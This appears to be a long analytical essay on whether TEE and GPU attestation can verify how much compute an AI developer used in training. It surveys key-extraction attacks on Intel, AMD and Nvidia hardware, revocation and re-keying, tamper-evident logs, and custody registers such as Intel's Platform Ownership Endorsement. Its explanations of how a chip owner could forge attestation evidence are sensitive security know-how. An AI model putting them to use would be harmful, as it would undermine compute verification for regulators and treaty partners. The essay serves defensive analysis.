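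If the attacker forges the CPU's report, no such software has to exist. The attacker forwards the verifier's nonce to a GPU somewhere else and gets back a fresh signature. That GPU passes the checks against Nvidia's certificate chain and online status service because nothing is wrong with it.

Intel (2026) offers a service that examines CPU and GPU evidence in one workflow. This doesn't solve the problem, because a forged CPU report and a genuine GPU report need not contradict each other. Putting the GPU report inside the CPU report doesn't help, since a forger with the PCK can put any GPU report there and sign the result. Including the CPU's identity in the nonce wouldn't work either, because the GPU signs whatever nonce its host passes on. To solve the problem, the GPU would have to sign something about its CPU that it had checked itself and that the host could not choose.

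A verifier with a list of the prover's GPUs could reject reports from unlisted GPUs and could notice if the same GPU seemed to be in two servers. But a prover with thousands of listed GPUs doesn't need to borrow any, because its own can supply genuine reports while they train an undeclared model.

Later research found a similar gap in the connection between a TEE and its users, which an attacker can exploit without forging a report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol for setting up an encrypted connection to a TEE. A client could verify a legitimate server but end up sending its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw is most dangerous for people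 who send secrets to a TEE, such as users of the affected WhatsApp feature. A verifier of training mostly receives evidence, so it has less to lose from a diverted connection than from a forged report.

### "Out of scope"

Neither manufacturer disputed the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that the attack compromised encrypted data, but says the company plans no mitigation because it also considers such attacks out of scope. Both companies had published technical papers years earlier that excluded some physical attacks from what their server TEEs were meant to stop.

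The security expert Bruce Schneier rejected this defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Many customers do want TEEs for that reason, and a promise to keep data from the company that runs the machine is worth less if that company can read the data with a $1,000 device. But the manufacturers are correct that they had not promised protection against physical attacks.

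The exclusion is tolerable for a customer of a large cloud company. The Ritual developer's essay describes the guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, and argues that an interposer attack there would be hard to hide. Somebody would have to bring in the equipment, install it in a running server and retrieve the data, and several people would know. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which an intruder would have to obtain separately. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

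None of these obstacles applies when the suspect is the prover, which owns the servers. It employs the guards, already controls the operating system, and can extract the keys in a workshop before it installs the servers in the data centre.

Random inspections for opened chips would also miss this attack, because the interposer fits between the memory module and its slot, so the prover doesn't have to open the processor. Once the prover has the key and removes the interposer, inspectors would find no damage to the processor. A seal or camera would have to protect the whole server, starting before the prover's first chance to open it.

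Operators in cryptocurrency networks are the closest existing parallel to a dishonest prover, because these networks often let anyone with a TEE join and operators can profit from cheating. Chuang and colleagues studied BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that an operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. The WireTap researchers recommended that such networks stop accepting arbitrary machines as trusted nodes. Several networks have since begun to check a processor's location or to accept only processors on a list.

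Designers of AI attestation have been slower to change their assumptions. *PAL*M*, published three months after TEE.fail, considers an adversary who controls the host machine and tries to forge reports by learning the signing key. It acknowledges that side channels can leak keys but leaves them to other defences, such as constant-time software, from which TEE.fail had already extracted keys. The scheme can still be useful where the hardware's owner has no reason to attack it, but its signatures would be weak evidence where the owner does.

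A lasting repair would require a new memory encryption engine. Chuang and colleagues call for research into encryption that varies with each write and still works for a terabyte of memory. *TEE Anchor* notes that the original SGX had encryption that varied with each write, but that Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The paper considered it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix. Programmers can make their software harder to attack, but the researchers expect this to be expensive. Those changes also wouldn't restore trust in Intel's reports unless Intel protected its own signing enclaves too.

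### No published theft of a GPU's own key

As of early December 2026, there is no known published extraction of a data-centre GPU's own attestation key. The bus attacks are hard to apply to these GPUs because their main memory is inside the same package as the processor. There is no slot for an interposer, and opening the package risks destroying the chip.

In the nearest result, *GPUBreach* (2026), one program recovered another program's keys from a GPU's memory. The attack uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, to give the attacking program access to all of the GPU's memory. On a desktop or workstation GPU, it looked for private keys that the other program was using for encryption. Each key stayed in memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, and the attack recovered 44 keys in 1,000 attempts. The GPU's own identity key is in its fuses, so access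 to the main memory doesn't expose it.

Owners have defeated other restrictions that Nvidia built into its hardware. Krohn (2026) announced in *FACEB13D exploit* that a team had unlocked the full computing performance and 64 gigabytes of memory on the CMP 170HX, a card that Nvidia sold with much of its capability disabled. The chip is related to the A100, which predates Nvidia's GPU attestation. The announcement concerns performance and memory, not signing keys.

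The lack of a published theft is only modest evidence that the GPU's key is safe. Intel's SGX had been on the market for about three years before researchers published the first full theft of its attestation key, and Nvidia's GPU attestation became generally available only in 2024. Researchers must also work out a design that Nvidia has only outlined. A forger has little reason to attack the GPU's key while the CPU's key is so much cheaper to steal.

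## 2018 to 2026: What revocation and per-chip keys can contain

A verifier can stop accepting signatures made with a stolen key, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia all provide ways to do this. These methods work well when the manufacturer knows which key leaked and has fixed the flaw that exposed it. But a prover that steals keys from its own chips won't report the theft, and Intel has no fix for the memory-bus attack on its current servers.

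### How manufacturers withdraw a key

Intel issues a certificate for each server processor's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) and publishes lists of certificates it has revoked. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines a separate list for each certificate authority, from Intel's root down to the authorities that certify individual chips.

A verifier can store these lists and check reports without contacting Intel each time. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, a manual for software that runs in enclaves, lists this as an advantage because applications depend less on the availability of Intel's service. But a stored list omits any key that Intel withdrew after the copy was made. The TEE.fail researchers demonstrated their attack with a bot that produced fake attestations using a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its lists to block the key and told verifiers to make sure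 their copies dated from after 9 November 2025. That was 12 days after the researchers, who had taken the key, disclosed the attack themselves. The sample checking program that came with the bot contained an older list, so it kept accepting the forgeries.

Nvidia's verifiers check each certificate's status with an online service. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, the service launched for the H100 in July 2023 and began covering the switches that connect GPUs in August 2024. A verifier can include a nonce in its request and check for it in the response, which prevents anyone from passing off an old response as new. If a certificate is on hold, Nvidia attaches a warning to the result, and a cautious verifier should treat that warning as a rejection. Nvidia can also revoke a version of the GPU's driver or boot firmware. According to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, users then have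 to switch to another version.

NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an Nvidia product for sites without an internet connection, which stores status information on the customer's premises. A secretive AI data centre could well be such a site. If the prover runs the local copy, it can decide how old that copy is, so the verifier should check the reports off-site against status information it has obtained itself.

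AMD issues a separate certificate for every combination of chip and firmware versions. Under the procedure described in IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, the verifier sends the product name, the chip's identity number and the security version of each firmware component, and AMD's server returns the certificate for the matching key. The verifier then compares the versions in the certificate with those in the report. The server also offers a revocation list, according to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). A verifier can reject old firmware without the list by refusing certificates for the old versions.

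### Re-keying after a repair

Revoking one certificate is a good response to the theft of one key. But a flaw like Foreshadow endangers the keys of every vulnerable chip, including keys that nobody has reported stolen. The manufacturer then has to repair the chips and give them new keys that unrepaired chips don't have.

Intel can certify new keys without handling the chips, because it keeps a copy of each chip's root provisioning key. As Sharemind explains, a processor instruction derives a key from this root key and the identity of whoever signed the requesting enclave, so only Intel's own certification enclave gets the real PCK, and a rogue enclave gets a different key. The instruction also uses the processor's security version, so a security fix changes the PCK. Intel computes the new public key from its copy of the root key and issues a certificate for it. For servers with several processors,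 Intel first checks that the machine is genuine and not revoked, then stores its root keys.

The verifier also needs new reference data to tell which versions are up to date. By default, Intel's service withholds this data for a year. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives the dates for a set of TDX repairs that Intel disclosed on 10 February 2026. A verifier that requested early data could get it that day. One that kept the default setting will get it on 10 February 2027, and until then will treat machines without the repairs as up to date.

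The delay is meant to protect honest users. Under EPID, machines were anonymous and often outside the control of the company that checked them. Intel explains that immediately marking every unrepaired machine as out of date could have shut out many users who hadn't had time to update. A verifier of AI training has much less reason to wait, because it deals with a few organisations with professional staff, and a flaw is easier to exploit once the manufacturer has disclosed it. The verifier should ask for early data and set a short deadline for repairs.

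AMD's method depends on raising a version number with each repair. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes flaws that could let someone with physical access run code on the Secure Processor. AMD considers such attacks outside its threat model but began releasing fixes in November 2025, nine months before it published the bulletin. According to a footnote, the fix for Milan left the boot loader's version unchanged. AMD lists a bit in the platform information that shows whether a machine has the fix. This bit protects a verifier less than a new key would, because if none of the other version numbers changed either, someone who stole the key before the fix could still use it to sign a forged report with the bit set.

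### When new keys do not help

Re-keying restores trust only if the repaired chip can protect its new key and the thief can't compute that key from secrets they already have.

| What happened | Can the manufacturer repair the chip? | Can the thief get the new key? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow exposed attestation keys | Yes, with microcode | No |
| TEE.fail exposed Intel PCKs | No | Yes, by repeating the attack |
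| Shen and Qin extracted Milan's root secret | Only until the owner reinstalls old firmware | Yes, by computing it |

A new PCK wouldn't stop TEE.fail, because Intel can't repair the memory encryption. Intel can update platform software and processor firmware, but it describes the processor's logic as immutable. Revoking certificates one at a time wouldn't help much, because the owner of any chip with the same memory encryption can steal another key. A verifier can fully protect itself only by refusing evidence that relies on those processors' signatures. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, that would exclude every Intel processor with TDX since the fourth-generation Xeon.

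On Milan, a thief with the root secret could compute the keys for any new firmware. If Intel's copies of the root provisioning keys leaked, re-keying would be similarly useless, since anyone with the root key could derive the new PCK as easily as Intel. heise online reports that Intel keeps these copies in a hardware security module in a protected data centre. *Physical integrity* suggests that a government could legally compel Intel or AMD to hand over such keys, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

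### Noticing a theft that nobody reports

Intel asks anyone who suspects malicious use of a key to report it. A cheating prover won't do so, and the theft may have happened long before the verifier began checking the chip. Elod raises this problem in a post on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*. An attacker could extract the key while the machine is offline, months or years before it is installed, and use the key later. The processor might also be second-hand. Elod asks whether physically auditing the machine and then sealing it would help. A seal could protect the key from then on, but an audit can't establish that the key was still secret before the machine was sealed, because the memory-bus attack needn't leave any mark on the processor.

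The verifier therefore has to look for contradictions in the evidence, such as two data centres presenting reports that seem to come from the same chip in the same hour. Verifiers have to share their records to notice this, because a regulator and a treaty partner who each see only one of the reports will find nothing wrong. A careful prover can avoid the contradiction, because it controls both the real chip and the stolen key and can stop the chip from signing while it uses the key elsewhere. Comparing records is more likely to catch cheaters who got the same key from a common source and don't know about each other.

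An inspector could catch a more careful prover if the chip kept its own record of what it had signed. Baker and colleagues proposed that chips count their certificates to prevent a prover from discarding any, and the same count could expose forgeries. If a chip's counter showed 12 signatures for the quarter and the verifier had received 90, 78 came from somewhere else. The prover could hide the gap by having the chip sign 78 meaningless statements, so a running hash of everything the chip has signed would be better than a count. But a prover that can run its own code on the core that keeps the record, as Shen and Qin did on Milan, could also falsify the record.

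Signatures for more work than a chip could have done would also reveal the theft of its key, but a prover that knows the limit will stay under it.

Evidence from a chip that should no longer be running is a clearer sign. Intel stops giving positive results for a processor model from the first round of re-keying after its support ends. But that rule covers whole models, and a verifier needs to know about individual chips. If a registered server breaks down, the prover could replace it with an undeclared one and keep signing with the broken server's key. The server count and power consumption would both look right. To prevent this, the verifier needs to record when each chip goes out of service and, ideally, watch someone destroy it.

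All of these checks depend on the prover making a mistake. If a small, disciplined team steals the keys, the verifier may be more likely to learn about it from a whistleblower or an intelligence agency, possibly months later.

### A key stolen in March and revoked in September

Suppose a prover starts using an eight-GPU server on 5 January 2026. On 10 March it extracts the PCK from the server's processor. An employee reports the theft in September, and Intel revokes the certificate on the 15th.

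The revocation stops any verifier with a current list from accepting the key, but the verifier must still decide what to do with the evidence it already has. If it rejects everything, it loses two months of evidence from before the theft. Accepting everything dated before 15 September would include 189 days in which the prover could sign anything. At 40% utilisation, the server could have performed about 5.2 × 10^22 operations in that time, and forty such servers could have performed 2.1 × 10^24, about twice the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty.

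Rejecting only what the server signed after 10 March requires more than the signatures, because a signature contains no reliable date. In August the prover could write a record dated 20 January, sign it with the stolen key, and claim that the file had been in storage since January. A log run by somebody else prevents this. When a server produces a record, the prover sends the record's hash to the log, and the log's operator notes when the hash arrived.

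| Date on the record | When its hash reached the log | Could the prover have forged it with the stolen key? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 20 January | No |
| 20 January | Never, and the verifier first saw the record in August | Yes |
| 2 June | 2 June | Yes |
| 20 September | 20 September | Yes, but the verifier rejects the key |

The log establishes the latest time someone could have made the signature, and the verifier's nonce establishes the earliest, because nobody could have signed the nonce before the verifier chose it. If the verifier sends a nonce at 9:00 and the log receives the hash at 9:05, someone made the signature between 9:00 and 9:05.

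The log's operator could also cheat, perhaps under pressure from the prover's government. To guard against this, the operator can arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree each day and send its top value to several independent parties. Adding a January entry in August would change the top value for January, and anyone with a copy would notice. Public logs of website certificates already use Merkle trees in a similar way.

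The log and its proofs take up little space. If 4,000 servers each submit one 32-byte hash an hour, the log grows by about 3 megabytes a day. After 90 days it contains 8.64 million entries, and even in a single tree, proving that one of them is there would take at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The prover doesn't disclose its records, and it can mix a random value into each hash to stop anyone from testing guesses about the contents. ExclaveFL, by Guo and colleagues, does this for hashes of training data. It keeps its signed records in an untrusted storage service, since any alteration would invalidate a signature. But a prover that has the signing key can replace old records with new ones and sign those too, unless an independent log prevents it.

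Software that checks today's revocation list will reject the genuine January record along with the forgeries, so the verifier should check each record when it arrives and keep the result. The date of the theft may also be in dispute. RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificates, lets a revocation list include the date on which the key probably leaked, but here the prover knows that date best and would benefit from giving a late one. Without a reliable witness, the verifier should doubt every record made since someone independent could last vouch for the server, or all of them, including January's, if nobody ever could.

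A log also doesn't stop a prover from submitting false records as it goes along, but it does force the prover to commit to them early. If a prover submits hashes of invented training data and weights every day in April, it can't change them in October to fit an inspector's questions.

### Phone owners who forge evidence

Android phones are a large-scale example of owners forging evidence about their own devices. Since 2016, apps have been able to request a signed statement from the phone's secure hardware about the phone and its software. Banks and other companies use such checks to refuse phones with a modified operating system. Some owners want to use both a modified system and their bank's app, so they have a reason to deceive the verifier.

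Manufacturers originally installed the attestation keys at the factory. Google didn't want apps to use these keys to track individual phones, so it told manufacturers to share each key among many phones, and suggested 100,000 phones per key. Some keys leaked and spread online. A phone owner with a leaked key can install software that answers the app's request with a statement describing an unmodified phone. The certificate chain leads to Google's root, and the bank sees what looks like one of the phones that share the key.

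Google publishes a list of revoked keys for companies to check and has repeatedly added leaked keys to it. After each revocation, owners of modified phones can look for another leaked key. Revoking a shared key also penalises everyone else whose phone has it, so it is hard to justify on suspicion alone. EPID had the same weakness on a larger scale, with millions of machines in a group.

Google's newer system, remote key provisioning, was optional in Android 12 and became mandatory for phones that launched with Android 13. Each phone generates its own key pair in secure hardware, and the manufacturer gives Google only the public half. The phone later uses the key pair to request short-lived certificates for new attestation keys. The factory no longer has a file of private keys that could leak, and Google can cut off one phone by refusing to renew its certificates.

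Short-lived certificates would help with AI chips too. If each certificate lasted a month, every verifier would reject the key in the earlier example by the middle of October, even if its revocation list was outdated. But short-lived certificates wouldn't have shortened the six months before anyone reported the theft. A thief who has the key that requests renewals can keep renewing the certificate. Renewal would be more useful if the chip had to generate a new key while an inspector was present, because the prover would then have to repeat the theft after every visit. This works only if the prover hasn't already extracted the root secret.

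### Per-chip and version-bound keys

Per-chip keys let a manufacturer revoke one chip's certificate without penalising the owners of other chips. They also let a verifier notice a repeated identity or a retired chip, unless the signatures hide which chip signed.

AMD lets cloud companies load their own key into its processors and use it for attestation, but a verifier of AI training should refuse this exception to per-chip keys. The key's certificate identifies the company and not the chip, so a verifier can't use it to count chips. Shen and Qin explain that the chip receives the company's key over a channel protected by the chip's own versioned key, the VCEK. The company's key is therefore no better protected than the VCEK.

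AMD's newer processors still contain the older, unversioned endorsement key to support older kinds of protected virtual machine. A verifier is protected against reinstalled firmware only if it requires the version-bound VCEK.

Each Nvidia GPU has a permanent device identity key, stored in fuses, that certifies its attestation key, which changes. Anyone who extracted the identity key could certify any attestation key they liked. Nvidia could revoke that GPU's identity certificate, but it couldn't give the GPU a new identity key, so the GPU could never again produce evidence that a verifier would accept.

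### Keys that erase their past

Cryptographers have studied another kind of changing key since the 1990s. The signer starts with a key k₁ and at the end of each period computes

k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), and so on

where H is a one-way function. After each step it erases the previous key. Someone who steals k₃ can compute k₄ and all later keys but can't go back to k₂. In AMD's scheme, by contrast, newer firmware can compute the keys of older versions. More elaborate forms of the idea, called forward-secure signatures, use one public key for all the periods, so the verifier doesn't need a new certificate each time.

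If the server in the earlier example had changed its key every month, the prover could not have used the key it stole in March to forge a record for January or February, even if there were no outside log. But this works only if the prover did not copy an earlier key. Because the prover owns the server from the start, it could extract k₁ on the first day and keep a copy.

The chip also has to be able to erase the old key permanently. Today's chips can't do this because they rebuild their attestation keys from secrets in fuses, which can't be erased. The key would have to be in rewritable memory that the owner couldn't read or restore to an earlier state. An outside log gives similar protection against backdating and works with existing chips, so it's the better choice unless the verifier has nobody it can trust to run one.

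### Keys from silicon variation

A physical unclonable function (PUF) gives a chip a secret that no one has to store in it. Tiny manufacturing differences make each memory cell tend to start up as either 0 or 1, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. The chip reads this pattern when it starts and hashes it into a key. Some cells vary between startups, so the chip also uses stored correction data, which doesn't disclose the key by itself. The key disappears when the power goes off.

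Deriving the key from a physically unclonable function (PUF) would protect against attacks that read a key from fuses or make the fuse circuits disclose it, as on Milan. It would do little against most of the other thefts, because the chip still has to rebuild the key and compute with it. Foreshadow and TEE.fail extracted keys that were in use, so it didn't matter how the chip stored the secrets behind them. Some PUFs can also be cloned, despite their name. In 2013 researchers in Berlin physically cloned a memory-based PUF, though they needed laboratory equipment that edits circuits with an ion beam.

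Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure that would lose its key when opened. This goes further because the enclosure would also protect the wires around the processor while the key is in use.

### Signatures from more chips

Requiring each server to sign for its own hours already forces a prover to steal about 4,000 keys to invent a run of 10^26 operations. A verifier could also ask other servers to countersign each report, but this works only if they have seen some of the work. Servers that train a model together constantly exchange data, so each could sign a hash of what it received from the others. A prover that secretly diverted 40 servers from a large, genuine job would then need to explain why the remaining servers had received nothing from them.

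Countersignatures don't help against an entirely invented job, because the only servers that could have observed the work are the ones that supposedly did it, and the prover already has their keys.

Combining signatures from different manufacturers is more promising because the prover may need a different attack for each. No one has published a theft of an Nvidia data-centre GPU's own key. But the GPU's report doesn't cover the training program, so its signature can't currently replace the CPU's as evidence of what ran. Nvidia would first have to make its GPUs measure the program or the data they process.

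### Signing keys outside protected memory

Guo and colleagues assume that the owner can read everything in a TEE's memory. They propose using an exclave instead, an environment that prevents changes to code and data but doesn't try to keep them secret. The only secret is the attestation key, which stays in a separate security core. The core signs each record directly for the training program, which has no session key for anyone to steal.

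AMD's Secure Processor is already such a core, but it has to identify the virtual machine that sent each request. The virtual machine protects its requests with a communication key stored in its own memory. An attacker who read that key from the memory bus could send the Secure Processor false records in the virtual machine's name and get genuine signatures on them. Guo and colleagues suggest replacing the key with a page of memory that only the virtual machine and the Secure Processor can access.

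AMD would have to change its firmware to do this, so Guo and colleagues tested their system with a virtual TPM, a program on the main cores that stands in for the Secure Processor. The virtual TPM signed a record in about 4 milliseconds, and the real Secure Processor needed less than 7, so a separate core is fast enough. They acknowledge that the virtual TPM gives weaker protection, because it shares caches and other parts of the CPU with programs an attacker controls. According to their paper, Intel plans to use separate security hardware to produce TDX reports in a future generation.

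A separate core would have protected the attestation keys that Foreshadow, SGAxe and TEE.fail exposed, so it is the most valuable of these changes for Intel's processors. But it isn't enough to keep secrets from a chip's owner, because voltage glitching and the attack on Milan both extracted secrets from AMD's separate core. An exclave also needs memory that the owner can't tamper with, and the servers that Battering RAM attacked didn't have it.

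### Replacing the signature algorithm

All of these designs assume that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. If someone found a way to compute private keys from public ones, they could sign for any chip without touching it. Revocation lists and certificates depend on signatures too, so the manufacturer would have to replace the whole chain.

A large enough quantum computer could do this to ECDSA, the algorithm that Intel's and AMD's attestation keys use. The US government has published post-quantum signature standards meant to resist such an attack.

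Changing the signature algorithm is harder on a chip than on a website, where the operator can install new software and certificates. Intel's and AMD's attestation keys come from secret values stored in the chips' fuses, and new firmware could in principle use the same values to derive keys for another algorithm. But the chip's unchangeable boot code has to accept that firmware first, and it checks the firmware's signature with a method fixed at manufacture. If that method fails, an attacker can load false firmware and pass it off as using the new algorithm.

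New firmware might be able to give existing Nvidia GPUs an attestation key for a new algorithm, but the device identity key in each GPU's fuses would still have to certify it. According to Gu and colleagues, that identity key is immutable, and Nvidia issued its certificate for use with the existing algorithm. The chain would therefore still depend on a signature made with the existing, weaker algorithm.

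Post-quantum signatures are also much larger. ML-DSA, one of the US standards, produces signatures of 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for AMD's current ones. A verifier could easily store them, since signatures from 32,000 chips would total less than 150 megabytes. Making them may be harder for the small security core, which has little memory and a report format that may have no room for them.

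An outside log would keep some of its value even if a signature algorithm were broken. The log's Merkle trees depend on hashes, and independent parties hold copies of the root hashes, so the log could still show that a record existed on a certain date. A verifier could keep trusting signatures made before anyone could forge them, but, as with a stolen key, it would be hard to determine when forgery became possible.

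## 2025 to 2026: Recording who physically controls each chip

After the memory-bus attacks of autumn 2025, blockchain networks that relied on TEEs stopped accepting attestation as sufficient proof, though some had previously admitted any machine with a valid report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* surveys the networks' responses and finds that every network that published a response either added a further admission check or already had one. Secret, whose test network had accepted the WireTap team's forged report, lets machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud join automatically. Other machines must be on a list of approved machines or be admitted by a network vote. BuilderNet already restricted participation by network address.

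Projects that had left the checking to others were more exposed. The company Automata provides software that verifies Intel reports on 11 blockchains, and the TEE.fail team's forged report passed the software's test version. Any application that relied on that check alone to admit machines lost its protection.

### What a valid report leaves out

A report identifies a chip and its software, but not the building the chip is in or the people who can open the server. For example, Google publishes the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines, and the Ritual developer's essay points out that anyone can run it on a server at home and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre. Since the memory-bus attacks, the same processor can be fairly safe in a guarded building but provide worthless evidence in somebody's workshop.

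The missing piece is a custody endorsement, a signed statement about who physically controls a particular chip. Microsoft and Amazon already supply something like it in their clouds. Each protected virtual machine on Azure has a virtual TPM with a certificate that leads back to Microsoft, and Amazon signs its Nitro system's reports directly. But on Azure, Intel's launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, not the customer's operating system, and outsiders can't confirm that the running layer matches the source code Microsoft has published. Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so its customers rely on Amazon for everything.

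### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel designed the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) so that any company that runs servers could vouch for them in a common format. It uses two identifiers. Every processor has a permanent Processor Registration ID, and the server as a whole gets a Platform Instance Identity (PIID) when it first starts.

*Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, explains the procedure. The operator first records the permanent identifier of each processor it buys. When a server starts, a manifest signed by Intel links the server's new PIID to the processors inside. The operator checks the manifest against its records and, if the processors are listed, signs an endorsement for that PIID.

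The endorsement contains the PIID, the owner's name, and a start and end date. The verifier receives it separately from the attestation report and checks that the endorsement's PIID matches the one in the chip's evidence. If they match, the verifier learns who owns the server and who signed the endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) leaves each verifier to decide which signers to trust.

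An operator should factory-reset a server when selling or retiring it. The reset gives the server a new PIID, so endorsements for the old one no longer match. A reset can also help after a key theft, because reports forged under the old PIID don't match current endorsements. Ordinary security updates don't change the PIID, so the operator can install them without endorsing the whole fleet again.

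If nobody resets the server, the endorsement stays valid until its end date. Intel's tool sets that date five years ahead by default, and the format has no way to withdraw a single endorsement. An operator can revoke the certificate it signed with, but this cancels every endorsement signed with it. Bronk and colleagues therefore suggest a separate certificate for each fleet or batch. Flashbots warns that a stolen server keeps its endorsed identity if the thief restarts it without a reset, and that a dishonest operator could hand endorsed servers to an accomplice in the same way.

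Adoption is at an early stage. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced a first tool that only extracted the identifiers. By July 2026, Intel's published tools could also create, sign and check endorsements, according to Bronk and colleagues. No cloud company is known to issue them, and nobody has announced an equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

### The Proof of Cloud registry

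POE requires an operator willing to sign. The Proof of Cloud Alliance was set up for cases where the operator can't or won't. Its *Proof of Cloud Website* describes a signed registry of cloud servers' hardware identities and lists Secret and Phala, the network behind dstack, as members. *Proof of Cloud*, an explainer from the company iExec, compares an entry to a car's identification number and says that several independent members must approve a machine before the alliance lists it.

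The alliance's plan has three levels. At level 1, people confirm that a particular provider controls a particular processor. Level 2 would replace their confirmation with cryptographic evidence from the server, and level 3 would add continuous monitoring. Only level 1 is known to be running. The Ritual developer's essay notes that checking processors one by one doesn't scale, and that the public log promised in the alliance's charter was not yet searchable.

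### Data Center Execution Assurance

The evidence for level 2 would come from Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which the 2025 paper *Proof of Cloud* proposes. Flashbots was working on DCEA before the autumn attacks, as its *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025) shows.

DCEA combines the Intel report with a statement from the server's TPM, for which the data centre has issued a certificate. In its stricter form, it works as follows:

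1. As the server starts, its TPM records the firmware, the hypervisor and the program that will act as a virtual TPM.
2. The virtual TPM gets a signing key that works only if the server started the approved software. The physical TPM signs a statement vouching for this key.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its Intel report.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives both the Intel report and a statement signed by the virtual TPM. It checks that the hash matches the key, that both documents describe the same software, and that the physical TPM's certificate comes from a data centre it trusts.

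The scheme is meant to stop an attacker from running the virtual machine at home and forwarding the TPM requests to a rented cloud server, because the Intel report would then contain the hash of a different key. Unlike a POE, DCEA also covers the hypervisor. The paper proves that the scheme works if nobody can forge the hardware's signatures. But an attacker with a stolen Intel key could write the rented server's hash into a false report. To catch this, the verifier would need a list of which processor belongs with which TPM.

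The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers that record what a virtual machine loads after launch, so it can't yet support the same checks.

| Measure | Who vouches for custody | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Azure and Nitro certificates | The cloud company | In use |
| POE | The operator, or another party signing for it | Draft specification and tools, no known issuer among cloud companies |
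| Proof of Cloud, level 1 | Alliance members who check the machine | In use on a small scale |
| Proof of Cloud, levels 2 and 3 | The data centre's certified TPMs, then continuous monitoring | Not known to be deployed |
| DCEA | The data centre, through certified TPMs | Prototype |

### When the prover signs for its own servers

Flashbots distinguishes between the parties that deploy the protected virtual machine, run the host software, and own the server and the building. Custody endorsements are useful to its customers because these can be different parties. A trader who distrusts whoever deployed the virtual machine may still trust the owner of the server and the building. *Proof of Cloud* calls the data centre a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" and rules out physical attacks by its owner.

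A prover that trains in its own data centre fills all three roles. If it signs a POE for one of its servers, the verifier learns only that the server belongs to the prover, which it already knew. Even an accurate endorsement doesn't address the danger, because someone would steal the key inside the prover's own building. DCEA has the same problem, since the prover would issue the certificates for the TPMs. DCEA's second signature also adds little protection, because the paper assumes that the host's software can read everything in the virtual TPM.

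An endorsement is more credible if the prover rents its chips, because the cloud company is then vouching for its own custody of them and has a reputation to protect. The Ritual developer's essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as arguing that a single whistleblower could destroy a multibillion-dollar business that stole from its customers. That is a decent reason to believe a large cloud company's endorsement if the AI developer using the servers is unrelated to it, but a weaker one if the company has invested heavily in the developer.

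The cloud company's endorsement is weaker still if the prover is a state whose laws bind the company. The essay notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. These letters don't order companies to forge evidence, but they show that a government can secretly obtain a company's cooperation. A treaty partner would have little reason to accept an endorsement from a company in the other state's jurisdiction.

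### Letting someone else sign

In Intel's format, Bronk and colleagues separate the party that signs an endorsement from the owner it names, so a cloud company or a provisioning service can sign on an owner's behalf. An inspectorate could use the same feature to sign for the prover's servers, and the verifier could refuse endorsements signed by anyone else. *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements* (Richardson, 2025) describes a similar need. A router may be unable to detect where in a cabinet it sits or which electrical circuit feeds it, so an auditor has to vouch for these facts.

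Before signing, the inspectorate needs to see the server, read the identifiers from the machine itself, and have grounds to believe that nobody can tamper with it afterwards, such as seals and repeat inspections. If it only copied identifiers from a spreadsheet that the prover sent, its signature would add no assurance. A POE can record the owner's name but not how the server was inspected or secured, so the inspectorate would have to keep those details in its own register or define an extended format. It should also choose an end date close to its next visit, well short of Intel's default of five years.

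Recording who controls each chip is a manageable task. A training run of 10^26 operations over 90 days needs about 4,000 eight-GPU servers. If registering each one took 15 minutes, ten inspectors could finish in two and a half working weeks. Treaty partners who don't trust a joint inspectorate could require both sides to sign each entry, much as the Proof of Cloud Alliance requires several members to approve a machine.

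An inspector could also watch the factory reset. This would partly answer Elod's question on Intel's forum about a key stolen before the verifier first saw the machine. After the reset, the stolen key would belong to an identity that the register doesn't list. The reset helps only if it replaces the signing key along with the PIID and, as with any new key, the thief doesn't have the root secret.

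### What a register of known chips achieves

If an independent party keeps the register and the verifier rejects evidence from any server that isn't on it, a prover can no longer use keys from processors it bought second-hand, attacked in a laboratory or obtained from another thief.

The register also fixes how many identities the prover has, which limits how much work it can certify. Compute accounting needs this limit because the prover could otherwise invent servers and claim work for them.

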